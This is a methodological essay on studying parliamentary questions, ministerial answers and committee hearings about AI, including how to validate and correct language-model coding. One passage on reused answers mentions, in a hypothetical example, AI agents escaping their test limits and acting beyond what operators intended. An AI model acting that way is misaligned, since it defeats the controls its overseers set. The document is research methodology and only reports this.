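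The committees' remits also differ from the experts'. Connecticut's group had to make recommendations on the state government's own use of AI, and Wisconsin's task force dealt with the workforce, so neither had much reason to discuss weapons. Migineishvili and colleagues compared Vermont's 2020 report with the repository as it stood in March 2025, which is the same mistake as marking an old question inaccurate because of a later discovery.

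How often experts mention a risk is also a poor measure of how much attention it deserves. The share of state reports that mentioned AI working worse for some groups than others was three times the share of the repository's documents that did. This is more likely because the problem matters a great deal to state agencies that use AI to make decisions about people than because the committees gave it too much attention.

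Comparing benefits and risks within each report avoids most of these problems. Migineishvili and colleagues also scored how deeply each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, with 0 for no mention, 1 for a brief one and 2 for a substantial one. The maximum total for an area was 36. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. No report mentioned risks for agriculture. Each report's remit and date were the same for both benefits and risks, so this comparison is better evidence of an imbalance than the one with the literature.

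An expert list of AI risks is most useful for finding subjects that no parliamentary question raised. Researchers should remove risks outside the legislature's powers and risks that experts had not yet identified at the time, then look for other explanations of any remaining gap before attributing it to ignorance.

### Testing the depth scale

The depth scale needs a codebook before people or language models apply it to a large corpus. For each level, the codebook should give a definition, clear examples and examples that narrowly fail. It should also include rules for difficult cases, such as the stock phrases and the questions about adequacy discussed earlier, and require coders to copy out the words that justify any code of 4 or 5. Researchers will revise the codebook as they try it out, so the questions they try it on must not appear in the final test.

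Two people should then code a new sample independently. Percentage agreement can mislead when deep questions are rare. If each coder places 10 per cent of questions at level 4 or 5, they would agree by chance on whether a question belongs there 82 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If they actually agree 90 per cent of the time, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.44, which suggests that the codebook needs work.

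Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can also account for the order of the levels, so that a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts for more than one between 4 and 5. By convention, an alpha above 0.8 is satisfactory, and one below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. The coders should discuss their disagreements and agree on a final code, but they should keep difficult questions in the sample, because removing them would make the model look more accurate than it will be on the full record.

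The coders should not know who asked a question or when. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, showed that such information can strongly affect a language model's labels. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos and asked four models to label each as positive, negative or neutral, once without a party name and once with each of four party names. Adding the name of the Greens made a positive label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and adding the name of the far-right Freedom Party made a negative label 17.2 points more likely. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, only these two party names affected human coders, but the names of the centrist parties also affected the models. The models are now old, but the experiment is easy to repeat with new ones.

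Dates could have a similar effect, because a person or a model may expect later questions to be better informed. Researchers can remove the date from the file and replace names that hint at it with neutral descriptions. For example, a question that mentions the AI Safety Institute probably dates from before the institute was renamed. Researchers can also adapt Vallejo Vera and Driggers' experiment by giving the model the same 200 questions twice, once labelled 2019 and once labelled 2026. If the questions receive higher levels when labelled 2026, the date is affecting the results.

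The test sample should include questions from every period of the study, in random order. Most AI questions are recent, so a simple random sample might contain only a few from 2018. A model could then score well overall while failing on the early years, and the trend depends on accuracy in both the early and recent years.

Researchers should code every question with the same model version. Vallejo Vera and Driggers found an alpha of only 0.55 between two OpenAI models coding the same statements. If a researcher codes the questions up to 2025 with one model and the 2026 questions with its successor, any measured change in depth may come from the switch. When a company withdraws a model, the researcher has to recode the whole corpus with the new one. Chueri and Törnberg used a preview version over two days in July 2026, so other researchers may not be able to repeat their coding exactly. A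 model that researchers can download and store avoids this problem.

Researchers should also choose the model and write the instructions before seeing any results. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) showed why in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They had 18 language models repeat 37 coding tasks from published datasets, using several versions of the instructions. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, once with the human codes and once with each set of model codes.

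Baumann and colleagues found that even the best models led to a different conclusion from the human codes about 31 per cent of the time, and more often for some tasks that involved frames or ideology. Results close to the threshold of statistical significance were the least reliable. Where the human codes showed no effect, a researcher free to choose among the models and instructions could have found one 94.4 per cent of the time. The newest models are stronger than those in the study, which included GPT-4o, but the study found that greater accuracy reduced the problem without removing it. A study of AI questions that reports only one model and one set of instructions should therefore state when the researchers chose them.

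### How uneven errors create a trend

A model can pass all these tests on average and still produce a false trend if it makes more mistakes in some years than in others. A fixed list of search terms can produce a false trend in the same way. Suppose a model searches two years of questions for those at level 4 or 5, with a precision of 0.9 in both years but a recall of 0.6 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

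| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Questions flagged | 60 | 90 |
| Correctly flagged (precision 0.9) | 54 | 81 |
| Recall | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Actual number of deep questions | 90 | 90 |

The number of deep questions is the number flagged, multiplied by precision and divided by recall. That gives 90 in both years, although the model flagged 50 per cent more questions in the second year. This could easily happen with questions about AI, because a codebook full of recent examples would help a model recognise recent questions better than old ones.

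Dividing by recall corrects the estimate only if the researcher knows recall accurately. Suppose the test sample contained 50 deep questions from each year. The first year's recall could then plausibly be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.74, which would put the number of deep questions anywhere from about 73 to 116. The number for the second year could be anywhere from about 82 to 99. The researcher could not rule out either a rise of a third or a fall of almost a third.

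Precision can also change from year to year, even if the model behaves the same way throughout. For example, a model might find 80 per cent of the questions about AI risk and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the others. In a year with 10,000 questions, of which 100 are about AI risk, it flags 80 correctly and 99 wrongly, so precision is 45 per cent. If the number about AI risk rises to 500, it flags 400 correctly and 95 wrongly, and precision is 81 per cent. The real number has risen fivefold but the number flagged has less than tripled, and a single precision score for the whole study would hide this.

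TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, found the same kind of error in real data. They studied Perspective, a classifier that detects abusive online comments, using 448,000 comments that people had also coded. Perspective was 92 per cent accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment abusive if the writer had mentioned their race or ethnicity. Abusive comments appeared to receive slightly fewer likes when they used Perspective's labels, but this relationship disappeared when they used the human codes.

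TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that errors which follow a pattern can distort a result in any direction. Many researchers assume that errors only make real effects look smaller, but the paper explains that this holds only in simple cases where the errors are random. Of the 48 studies they reviewed that used classifiers on text, 85 per cent reported scores such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results.

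### Correcting the estimates with a random sample

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) proposes a correction called design-based supervised learning. A language model codes every text, and experts code a random sample of the texts. The researcher uses the differences between the two sets of codes to adjust the results for the whole corpus.

The experts' sample must be random, and the researcher must know each text's chance of selection. Suppose a half-year contains 10,000 questions and experts code 500 of them, so that each question has a 1 in 20 chance. Let *M* be the model's code for a question, with 1 for level 4 or 5 and 0 for anything lower, and let *E* be the experts' code. A question that the experts did not see keeps the value *M*. A question that they did see gets the value

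*M* + 20 × (*E* − *M*)

The multiplier is 20 because each question in the sample represents 20 in the corpus. Each question has a 1 in 20 chance of receiving an adjustment of 20 × (*E* − *M*). Averaged over all the samples the researcher might have drawn, the adjustment is therefore *E* − *M*, and adding it to *M* gives exactly *E*, however inaccurate the model is.

Suppose the model flags 600 of the 10,000 questions as deep. In the experts' sample, it misses 13 deep questions and wrongly flags three. The net error of 10 questions, multiplied by 20, adds 200, so the corrected estimate is 800. In the following half-year, the model flags 780 of another 10,000 questions. It misses four deep questions in the sample and wrongly flags three, so the correction adds 20 and the estimate is again 800. The model's uncorrected count therefore rises by 30 per cent although the corrected estimate stays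 the same.

The experts' sample could have produced an estimate without the model. In the first half-year, 40 of the 500 questions were deep, which also gives 800 for the full set. Including the model reduces the margin of error. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 560 to 1,040 with the experts' codes alone, and from about 640 to 960 with the model as well. A better model would narrow the interval further.

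In the full method, *M* can be the language model's own code or a prediction from a second statistical model, which learns from the experts' codes how the language model's mistakes vary with facts such as the year or the type of question. The researcher divides the texts into groups and predicts each group using only the others, so that no expert code influences the prediction for its own text. The chance of selection for expert coding can also vary. A study might have experts code one in five questions from 2018 and one in 50 from 2026, as long as it uses the right multiplier for each. But every text must have some chance of selection, so a study can't give the experts only the questions that were difficult for the language model.

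Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one, about misinformation, a language model was 77.6 per cent accurate, and they used only 100 expert codes to estimate how common each category was. The 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true figure less than 1 per cent of the time without the correction and 96 per cent of the time with it. The correction is still needed when the model is more accurate. In a simulation where the model was 90 per cent accurate, uncorrected 95 per cent intervals contained the true figure only 40 per cent of the time.

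The main drawback of these corrections is that they make small changes harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections of this kind reduced false findings to the expected level but raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. A study with 100 expert codes per year might therefore miss a real change in the depth of questions. It should report the smallest change it could have detected, so that readers do not mistake a weak test for evidence that nothing changed.

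The corrected figures will also include any mistakes the experts make, such as misunderstanding a question about AI agents. The correction applies only to texts in the corpus, so it cannot replace the check for questions that the original search missed.

The method is designed for studies in which the code is the outcome, such as a trend in depth over time. A study might instead use depth to explain something else, such as whether ministers give fuller answers to deeper questions. TeBlunthuis and colleagues offer a different correction that covers both cases, but it relies on a statistical model of how the errors arise. For a simple trend, a random sample with known selection probabilities is safer because it doesn't need that model.

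## What ministerial answers reveal about the executive

Researchers can use the depth scale to study legislators and their offices, but to study the executive they have to read the replies. Ministerial answers are the closest of these records to the government's own position. Ministers approve them, and according to the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons, a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament should expect to offer their resignation. If a figure in an answer is wrong, the department has to correct it. Alex Parsons of mySociety told the Procedure Committee in May 2026 that his charity had surveyed readers of its alerts, and that civil servants in the Department for Work and Pensions found answers a good source of up-to-date policy from the minister.

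Answers also leave out much of what officials know, as John Slinger's exchange about chatbots and elections showed.

### Pressures on the people who draft answers

Official advice on drafting answers is mixed. The guide from the Office of the Leader of the House tells officials to answer the question and not to rehearse existing policy lines. A Civil Service post recommends keeping "some pre-prepared lines" to hand and balancing the department's key messages with the member's needs.

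The tension between informing Parliament and presenting policy favourably is old. Guidance that a minister read into the record in Hansard (1996) told officials that ministers want to present their policies "in a positive light", but that officials should not omit information merely because it was embarrassing. It also warned against drafts that were "literally true but likely to give rise to misleading inferences". Earlier that year, the Scott inquiry had reported on arms exports to Iraq. When the inquiry asked one civil servant whether the practice was to give away as little as possible, the civil servant replied "in some circumstances, yes".

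A draft answer can also pass through many readers who have no expertise in the subject. *Revealed*, a politics.co.uk story from William Hague's time as Leader of the House (2014–15), describes leaked Ministry of Justice instructions. It reports that at least ten people had to approve each answer before it reached the minister's office. The list it prints includes special advisers, the head of news and press officers, though these are people officials had to copy in, which is a weaker requirement than approval.

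Officials or ministers at the Department for Education sent back 28 per cent of draft answers in late 2025 and 23 per cent in early 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a minister's letter, *Letter from Josh MacAlister OBE MP, following up on evidence session* (2026). Ministerial redrafts rose slightly, to 12 per cent. The public never sees the first drafts, so it cannot tell whether redrafting made the answers fuller or vaguer.

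Sir Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House, told the Procedure Committee in June 2026 that departments "need to be a bit more careful" on some questions, and that some would ask themselves how much of the information they needed to put out.

### Coding an answer

Psychologists have studied evasion for decades, mostly in broadcast interviews. Peter Bull and Kate Mayer's *How Not to Answer Questions in Political Interviews* (1993) analysed eight television interviews with Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock from the 1987 election campaign. Both leaders failed to answer more than half of the questions. Bull and Mayer sorted these failures into eleven types, including ignoring the question, acknowledging it without answering, attacking it, attacking the interviewer, declining to answer, giving half an answer, and claiming to have answered already.

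Ministers rarely attack the questioner in writing, so a study of written answers can use fewer categories. The examples below are all replies about AI, most of them about its risks.

| Code | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | The reply settles the question as the member put it, even if the answer is no | Would the minister propose AI safety laws? He intended to place binding requirements on the companies developing the most powerful models (January 2025) |
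| Partly answered | The reply settles one part of the question, or a narrower version of it | Had the science department used AI to help draft legislation or policy? Officials use approved AI tools in their work, and ministers had not drafted legislation with AI (April 2026) |
| Deflected | The reply is about the subject but leaves the question open | How does the department define AI loss of control? The minister described research on it (February 2026) |
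| Refused | The minister declines to give the information | Which other companies gave the AI Security Institute early access to their models? The minister would not give "a running commentary" (January 2026) |
| No answer | The department sends a holding reply or the standard wording for the end of a session | Had the Cabinet Office used AI to help draft legislation or policy? It had no time to reply before the session ended (April 2026) |

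Coders should record separately whether a reply contains a named body, a budget, a date or a test that a reader could check. The January 2025 reply answered the question and named a body, the AI Safety Institute, but gave no date for the promised requirements. In November 2026 a Commons committee still listed the lack of legal powers to access AI models as a gap in British regulation. A researcher who coded only responsiveness would have given the January 2025 reply the highest score. Replies can also be specific without being responsive. In October 2025 an MP asked about compulsory testing of advanced AI, and the minister replied that more than 30 models had been tested, which can be checked but does not answer whether testing should be compulsory.

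Coders need the most practice telling partial answers from deflections. When an MP asked about drafting across the science department, Kanishka Narayan's denial, recorded by Parallel Parliament, covered only ministers. A hurried coder could easily read it as a "no" for the whole department.

Deflections can be even harder to spot when the reply uses the same words as the question. In April 2026 an MP asked Campbell what effect the quality of answers had on the number of questions, presumably suspecting that poor answers lead members to ask again. Campbell reversed cause and effect, replying that the rising number of questions "inevitably has an impact on the quality of the answers", according to the UK Parliament record. Embeddings would rate the question and answer as a close match.

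Language models may be able to do some of this coding. *I Never Said That* (Konstantinos Thomas and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of more than 3,000 questions and answers from interviews with American presidents. People labelled each answer as a clear reply, an ambiguous one or a clear non-reply, and then chose among nine finer labels, such as dodging, answering in general terms or claiming ignorance. In a 2026 competition based on this work, the best programs reached an F1 score of about 0.9 for the three broad labels but about 0.7 for the nine finer ones.

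That gap is a reason to have a model pick out the clear answers and people read the rest. The scores may not carry over to Westminster, because presidents speak off the cuff, whereas British officials have days to write a deflection that resembles an answer. Researchers should code a few hundred ministerial answers by hand and test the model against them before trusting it, as they would for the depth scale.

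Ministers often reply that the government does not hold the information, and these replies are worth flagging separately. They can show that the executive has never measured something, or only that nobody had done a simple calculation. In January 2025 Lucy Powell, then Leader of the House, told an MP that the average cost of answering a written question was "not held", according to the UK Parliament record. The government had a 2012 estimate of £164, which Campbell's office had adjusted for inflation to about £230 by June 2026.

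### One question, three departments

When members send the same question to several departments, researchers can see how much replies vary for reasons other than knowledge. The question about drafting legislation and policy with AI went to at least three departments between 10 and 14 April 2026. Narayan gave a partial denial. Ian Murray, the minister replying for the culture department, gave a fuller answer, saying that officials across government used AI in drafting legislation, most commonly to check and critique it (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*, 2026). The Cabinet Office sent only the standard wording that it had "not proved possible" to respond before the session ended (Parallel Parliament, *Cabinet Office*, 2026).

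The Cabinet Office more likely ran out of time or did not make the question a priority than replied as it did because the centre of government knew little about its own use of AI. The culture department received its question a day later and replied a day earlier. A researcher who saw only the Cabinet Office's reply would miss this comparison and might infer a lack of knowledge.

Agreement between departments can also be misleading. When members send similar questions to three or more departments, the Cabinet Office chooses one department to write guidance for the others. Ten similar replies about AI procurement might therefore reflect one official's thinking, so a study should not count them as the positions of ten departments.

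### When departments reuse text

If an earlier answer fully covers a new question, the minister may refer the member to it by date and number, and a program can find these replies by searching for "I refer the hon. Member". Sentences copied from an earlier answer without acknowledgment are harder to find. The usual method is to break each answer into overlapping runs of, say, five words and calculate the share of runs that also occur in an earlier answer.

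Campbell's replies about the quality of answers are a good test. In November 2025, according to the UK Parliament record, he told an MP that he had written to the whole Cabinet and spoken with departmental parliamentary clerks about the importance of full answers. He used the same sentence the following March, in Parallel Parliament's *Leader of the House* (2026), but added "and Permanent Secretaries" after the clerks. Up to the word "full", the March version has 28 words and therefore 24 five-word sequences. Seventeen of these (71 per cent) also occur in the November version, and the other seven each contain at least one of the three added words.

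Any reader would call it the same sentence, so a cutoff of 90 per cent would be too strict. But the three added words are its only new information, and they matter because permanent secretaries are the most senior officials in their departments. Once a program has found a match, a person should read the words that changed.

Ministerial answers often reuse text after the minister who first signed it has left. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2024) includes an October 2024 reply in which Powell wrote that the government's position on parliamentary questions and freedom of information was "unchanged". In the UK Parliament record, Campbell used the same word thirteen months later, after 23 consecutive words identical to Powell's. A study would be wrong to attribute the line to either minister's personal views.

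A line that never changes may reflect a settled policy that officials review and keep, or it may be text that nobody has thought about since it was written. Powell and Campbell's line stated a settled policy, but Campbell acknowledged to the Procedure Committee that departments had not applied it consistently.

Events help to separate the two explanations. Suppose ministers gave the same reply about autonomous AI systems, word for word, in June and October 2026. Between those dates, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits, and Narayan had told the Commons in September about agents taking actions that their operators never intended. The unchanged answer would suggest that the department had neglected to update the text, but not necessarily that it had neglected the subject, because Narayan's statement shows it was following events.

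Reused answers also inflate counts. If the science department sent the same paragraph about the AI Security Institute to 40 members, a program would count 40 answers that named a body. A study should report the number of distinct texts as well as the total number of answers.

### Refusals, blocks and the cost limit

Departments that withhold information are supposed to admit it and explain why in terms similar to the Freedom of Information Act's, for example that release "would prejudice commercial interests". Explicit refusals are therefore fairly easy to code. Their effect on later questions is harder to see, because a refusal can block MPs from asking again. In Westminster Brief's *Points of Order*, the Deputy Speaker cited the *Erskine May* rule against repeating a refused question in the same session.

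MPs complained to the Procedure Committee that they often could not tell how far a block extended, and Campbell agreed that more explanation would be better.

Ministerial answers are especially likely to understate what a government knows about AI security. The British government probably knows most about the subjects it has most reason to keep secret, such as how much a model helps someone attack a power grid or build a weapon. Its answers could easily make it look better informed about school chatbots than about AI-enabled cyber attacks, when the reverse is true.

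Scoring refusals as zero would build that distortion into the results, and dropping them would hide it. Suppose members ask 100 questions about AI security. Ministers refuse 40, and 30 of the other 60 replies contain specific information. The share of informative replies is 50 per cent if the researcher leaves out refusals and 30 per cent if the researcher counts them as uninformative. If ministers could have given specific information in all 40 refused cases, the department's true capacity would be 70 per cent. The data therefore support only a range of 30 to 70 per cent, which still excludes questions that a block stopped members from asking.

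Ministers can also refuse to answer a written question if doing so would cost more than £850. According to the UK Parliament record, this threshold is 140 per cent of the £600 limit for freedom of information requests, or £840, rounded to the nearest £50. It does not apply to oral questions, and departments should still provide any part of the information that is readily available. Departments do not have to publish a cost estimate when they refuse. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would require one, Powell replied that it was for each department to decide how to respond, according to the UK Parliament record.

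Parsons pointed out to the committee that if officials cannot find information within the cost limit, the department cannot easily find it for its own use either. If a department refused on cost grounds to list the AI systems it uses to make decisions about benefits, that would be evidence that it had no such list. The inference is weaker for information the department would never need, such as a count of emails that mention AI.

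### What freedom of information requests add

MPs told the Procedure Committee that they had failed to get information through written questions and later found it through requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request recorded information from a public body. In theory, a member who asks a written question should get at least as much as someone who makes such a request. In September 2026 the committee concluded that departments "must never withhold" from an answer anything they would release under the Act, and that they should sometimes go further because the government is accountable to Parliament.

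Campbell attributed the differences partly to time, since officials may have four days to answer a named day question and much longer for a freedom of information request. Ministers sign off written answers, but Eirian Walsh Atkins, who runs the Cabinet Office's freedom of information work, told the committee that they do not usually sign off responses to requests. Her colleague Clare Brunton said that in her area the same person would deal with a question and a request on the same matter.

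When a ministerial answer differs from a response under the Freedom of Information Act, the official often knew the same things in both cases, and the difference is in what the department chose, or had time, to publish. A researcher could take a sample of deflected answers about AI, request the same information under the Act, and see how often the department releases it.

Requesters can also challenge a refusal, but members who ask written questions cannot. Warren Seddon of the Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator, told the committee that 20 to 30 per cent of internal reviews in central government change the original decision. His office then at least partly upholds about 55 per cent of the complaints it receives. People presumably challenge the refusals that look weakest, so these figures would overstate the error rate for refusals in general. Even so, they give reason to doubt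 that every refusal to answer a written question was justified. Farrah Bhatti told the Procedure Committee that the clerks who edit questions have no role in answers, so nobody in the Commons checks these refusals.

### Rising volume and AI drafting

Campbell's admission that the volume of questions affects the quality of answers makes trends harder to study. The number of questions doubled between 2024 and 2025, so answers about AI may have become vaguer simply because officials had less time for each one.

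The best control for a department's answers on AI is its answers on other subjects. Suppose a department fully answered 60 per cent of its AI questions in 2024 and 45 per cent in 2026, while its rate for all other questions fell from 64 to 48 per cent. Both rates fell by a quarter, so the decline would not be evidence that the department had become less open or less knowledgeable about AI in particular.

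AI tools could have the opposite effect by helping officials write longer and more detailed answers in the same time. Feryal Clark's reply showed that the science department allows their use and has officials review every response. According to the UK Parliament record for February 2026, the government as a whole keeps no figures on how often officials use AI for answers and has only general guidance on AI, with no policy specific to written questions. The Procedure Committee welcomed the use of AI to speed up answers, provided that ministers keep full responsibility for the content.

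Irish departments have stricter rules. *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from TDs, the members of the Dáil. If departments enforce the ban, Irish answers could serve as a rough comparison for British ones. If answers became longer or more detailed in Britain from 2024 but not in Ireland, that would be consistent with AI drafting, though a change in British politics or staffing could also explain it.

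Researchers cannot identify individual AI-drafted answers from the public record, but they can check whether the length, detail or reuse of answers changed at about the same time on every subject. A change that affected hospital and fisheries answers as much as AI ones would probably come from how officials write rather than from what they had learned about AI.

### A question and its follow-up

A member who is unhappy with an answer can submit another question that begins "Pursuant to the answer of", followed by the date and number of the earlier exchange. Researchers can use these references to follow a subject from one answer to the next. One such chain is about the House of Commons' own use of AI. Nick Smith, an MP, answered for the House of Commons Commission, so the answers have the same form as a minister's but come from Parliament, not the executive.

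On 18 May 2026 an MP asked whether the Table Office used AI to review written questions or to "card" them (query them with the member). Smith replied on 29 May (UK Parliament record) that clerks had begun using an AI feature that month. It lists earlier questions at least 80 per cent similar to a new one, so that staff can check for duplicates. On 28 August Kevin Hollinrake, a Conservative MP, asked what assessment the Commission had made of the feature's accuracy. Smith began his reply of 11 September (UK Parliament record) by repeating his May sentence about 80 per cent similarity, with one word changed. He added that the Table Office found the tool helpful, that staff still made the decisions, and that members could ask for a demonstration.

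| Reply | Responsiveness | New or repeated | Checkable details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May | Answered | New | Start date, name of the system, 80% cutoff |
| 11 September | Deflected | 27 of 106 words repeated; some new text | 80% cutoff, already published |

Hollinrake asked about accuracy, and the September reply gives no figure for it, though a coder could argue that calling the tool "helpful" is an assessment and therefore a partial answer. The 80 per cent is the level of similarity at which the program lists a question, not an accuracy rate, and it could be the same whether the tool found every duplicate or hardly any. To measure accuracy, the Table Office would have to report precision and recall.

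Officials knew more than the September reply contained. In June, Bhatti had told the Procedure Committee that the tool was helping to find duplicates, and that one MP had submitted 16 questions in a day, seven of which repeated their own earlier questions. This would not have answered Hollinrake either, because it was an anecdote about the tool's successes.

Across all subjects, the Hansard Society found that follow-ups of this kind made up only 5.4 per cent of written questions in the second half of 2024, 7.9 per cent in the first half of 2025 and 6.8 per cent in the second. It concluded that this share was too stable for poor answers to be driving the overall rise in questions by forcing members to ask again. Applying these percentages to its totals gives about 1,400 more follow-ups in late 2025 than in late 2024, or 9 per cent of the increase in questions. The search would miss members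 who asked again without using the formula.

The same search could show whether answers about AI satisfy members less than answers on other subjects do. If 200 questions about AI followed the overall rate of about 7 per cent, about 14 would be follow-ups, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 21. If there were 30, a researcher would have to read them to find out why. The cause might be poor answers, one persistent member, or an answer so informative that it prompted more questions.

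## Measuring engagement in committee hearings

Committee hearings come closer than written questions to showing what a member understands, because the member asks follow-ups within seconds and has to word them without help from a clerk or a department. The reply to a written follow-up may take weeks. Hearings are also harder to measure, because other people do much of the talking and members often speak for an audience outside the room.

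### Separating members' words from witnesses'

Mention rates calculated from a whole hearing transcript can misrepresent members' engagement, because they include what witnesses say. Suppose witnesses speak 28,000 words at a hearing on AI and members speak 12,000. The witnesses mention a risk of AI five times per thousand words, and the members once. The whole transcript then has 3.8 mentions per thousand words. If the committee holds a second hearing with the same word counts, but the witnesses mention risk only once per thousand words, the rate falls to 1.0. The members would appear to have lost interest in AI risk, although they said as much about it as before.

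Park (2021), in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, separated the speakers in the transcripts of 12,820 House of Representatives hearings from 1997 to 2016. Committees label speakers inconsistently and sometimes print written testimony in the middle of the discussion, so Park used a program and made many corrections by hand. This produced 1,026,677 statements by members, slightly less than half of everything in the transcripts. The rest was witness testimony and procedure. Park dropped any statement of 80 words or fewer that contained a procedural word such as "recognize" or "adjourn", but kept longer ones in case they also contained something substantive.

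Programs often identify speakers by surname, which a witness and a member can share. For example, Brad Smith of Microsoft testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI in 2023, and Congress has several members called Smith. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) checked each name against the committee's membership, which settles most of these cases.

### Prepared statements and follow-up questions

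Members usually read opening statements that they or their staff have prepared, so these are evidence about the member's office, much like written questions. The first question in a member's five minutes is often prepared too. Follow-up questions are better evidence of the member's own understanding, because a member who notices a gap in the witness's answer, or applies it to a case the witness did not mention, has had to understand at least part of it.

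Coders should classify a question as prepared if the member could have written it before the hearing began. Otherwise it is a dependent follow-up, and they should also record whether it adds anything about the subject, because some follow-ups do not. *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight* (Eldes, Fong and Lowande, 2023) quotes an exchange about a $300 million federal contract that had gone to a 19-year-old. Congressman Lynch asked whether anybody had been fired, and the witness said no one had. Lynch had him repeat this and called it a shame. His reaction depended on the answer but required no knowledge of procurement.

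Few researchers have compared the opening statements in a hearing with the question session. *What Is Being Argued (WIBA)?* (Irani, Park and colleagues, 2024) does so for 26 congressional hearings on abortion and 14 on genetically modified organisms. The researchers' program looked for arguments, meaning claims backed by at least one reason, and measured how closely each argument in the opening statements resembled those in the question session. Question sessions on abortion contained more new arguments and topics than those on genetically modified organisms.

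Irani and colleagues offered this method as a quick test of a long scholarly dispute over whether committees learn from hearings or members only display what they already know. It does little to settle the dispute, because a new argument in the question session may come from a witness, and a member who makes one may have known it before the hearing. The method could still help with AI hearings if researchers ran it only on members' follow-ups and used it to pick out exchanges worth reading.

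### Grandstanding

Park mainly studied grandstanding, the use of hearings to send political messages. Park counted a statement as grandstanding if the member praised or denounced someone, took a position on a policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass a witness. Factual descriptions and questions that sought information were at the other end of the scale. Online workers who had passed a test made 30,000 comparisons between pairs of paragraphs, drawn from a set of 3,000, and chose the more grandstanding one each time. A statistical model trained on their choices then scored all the other statements. On 300 paragraphs that Park had held back, the model's scores correlated at 0.70 with the workers' own.

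The same member grandstanded more when in the minority party than when in the majority, by 0.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100 under divided government and by 1.3 points when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. Both differences are modest, since a member's score typically varied by 4.3 points over time. Members of the most powerful committees, apart from the chairs, also grandstanded more, as did members of committees on foreign affairs and national security. Park's explanation is that members who have little power to pass laws make speeches instead.

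Changes in majority control matter for any study that follows one person over several years. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Senate subcommittee that held six hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024. His party lost its Senate majority in January 2025. If Park's findings for the House also hold in the Senate, Blumenthal would have started to sound more political then, whatever he knew about AI. Researchers should report majority and minority members separately, and chairs separately from both.

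The subject of the hearing matters too. LSE's *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (2024), a post about a more recent study, predicts that grandstanding will continue unless members focus on specific proposals. The data should therefore record whether a hearing is about a bill or about AI in general.

A high grandstanding score does not mean that a member knows little. In one of Park's training examples, a member praised a programme and asked why the witness wanted to cut it by nearly 40 per cent. Workers were supposed to rate this as more grandstanding than a question about how to keep the military health system supplied with trained staff, which contained no facts. The first question would probably score higher on the depth scale because it includes a checkable figure.

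Eldes and colleagues tested whether seeking or presenting information and being confrontational are opposites. They asked current and former congressional staff who organise oversight hearings to compare whole exchanges between members and witnesses, first for how much information the member presented or requested and then for how confrontational the member was. In the staff's judgments, the two were slightly positively correlated. In the judgments of people without this experience, who compared the same exchanges, they were strongly negatively correlated. The second group spent about as long on the task and was about as consistent, so Eldes and colleagues concluded that these people lacked the context to recognise information in a hostile question.

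That result is a reason for caution about Park's scale, which online workers built and which puts information and attack at opposite ends. The same caution applies to using a language model to code AI hearings. People who know both AI and how hearings work should check the model's codes, and the model should receive the whole exchange, since a run of simple questions may lead up to a difficult one.

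### Analytical claims

Kevin Esterling's work on Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, comes closest to treating hearings as evidence of ability. In *Buying Expertise* (2007), he estimated each committee member's capacity for analysing policy. Members with greater capacity took part in more analytical discussion at hearings and talked less about the symbolic side of policies, which interests constituents. They also attracted more campaign contributions. Esterling thinks this is because interest groups prefer to give to members who can write effective laws.

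The coding rules appear in the supplement to Esterling and Park (2024), *Flexible Estimation of Policy Preferences for Witnesses in Committee Hearings*. Coders sort members' sentences into 20 types, most of which fall into three groups. Falsifiable sentences make a general claim that a researcher could test, such as "Cataracts is one of the most significant causes for decreased vision". Opinion sentences state values, recommendations or beliefs. Anecdotal sentences, such as a remark about which hospitals in the member's state are doing well, draw on the speaker's own experience or district.

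These rules are easy to apply to AI. At the first of Blumenthal's hearings, Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said that AI could turn a website sketched on a napkin into working code. That claim is falsifiable and true. At the second, Blumenthal said he did not think a pause in AI development was going to happen, which is an opinion because he presented it as his own belief. A coder following Esterling's rules would also mark a false claim, such as that AI had already cured cancer, as falsifiable, so hearings need a separate code for accuracy, as written questions do.

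Ban and colleagues measured the analytical content of witness testimony in the House transcripts for 1997 to 2016. They listed words associated with analysis and calculated the share of each witness's words that were on the list. Officials and researchers from universities and think tanks had the highest shares, and private citizens and religious groups the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was 1.7 percentage points, or about 32 extra keywords in an average testimony of 1,923 words. This is a rough measure, since a witness can use these words without analysing anything, but it shows that the choice of witnesses affects what a committee hears.

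### Who testifies about AI

Ban and colleagues assembled the fullest record of who testifies to Congress, covering 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Committees with no bill in front of them invited relatively more officials, universities and think tanks. Committees considering a particular bill invited relatively more trade associations, unions and membership groups, which could tell them who would support or oppose it. This suggests that members use some hearings to learn about a subject.

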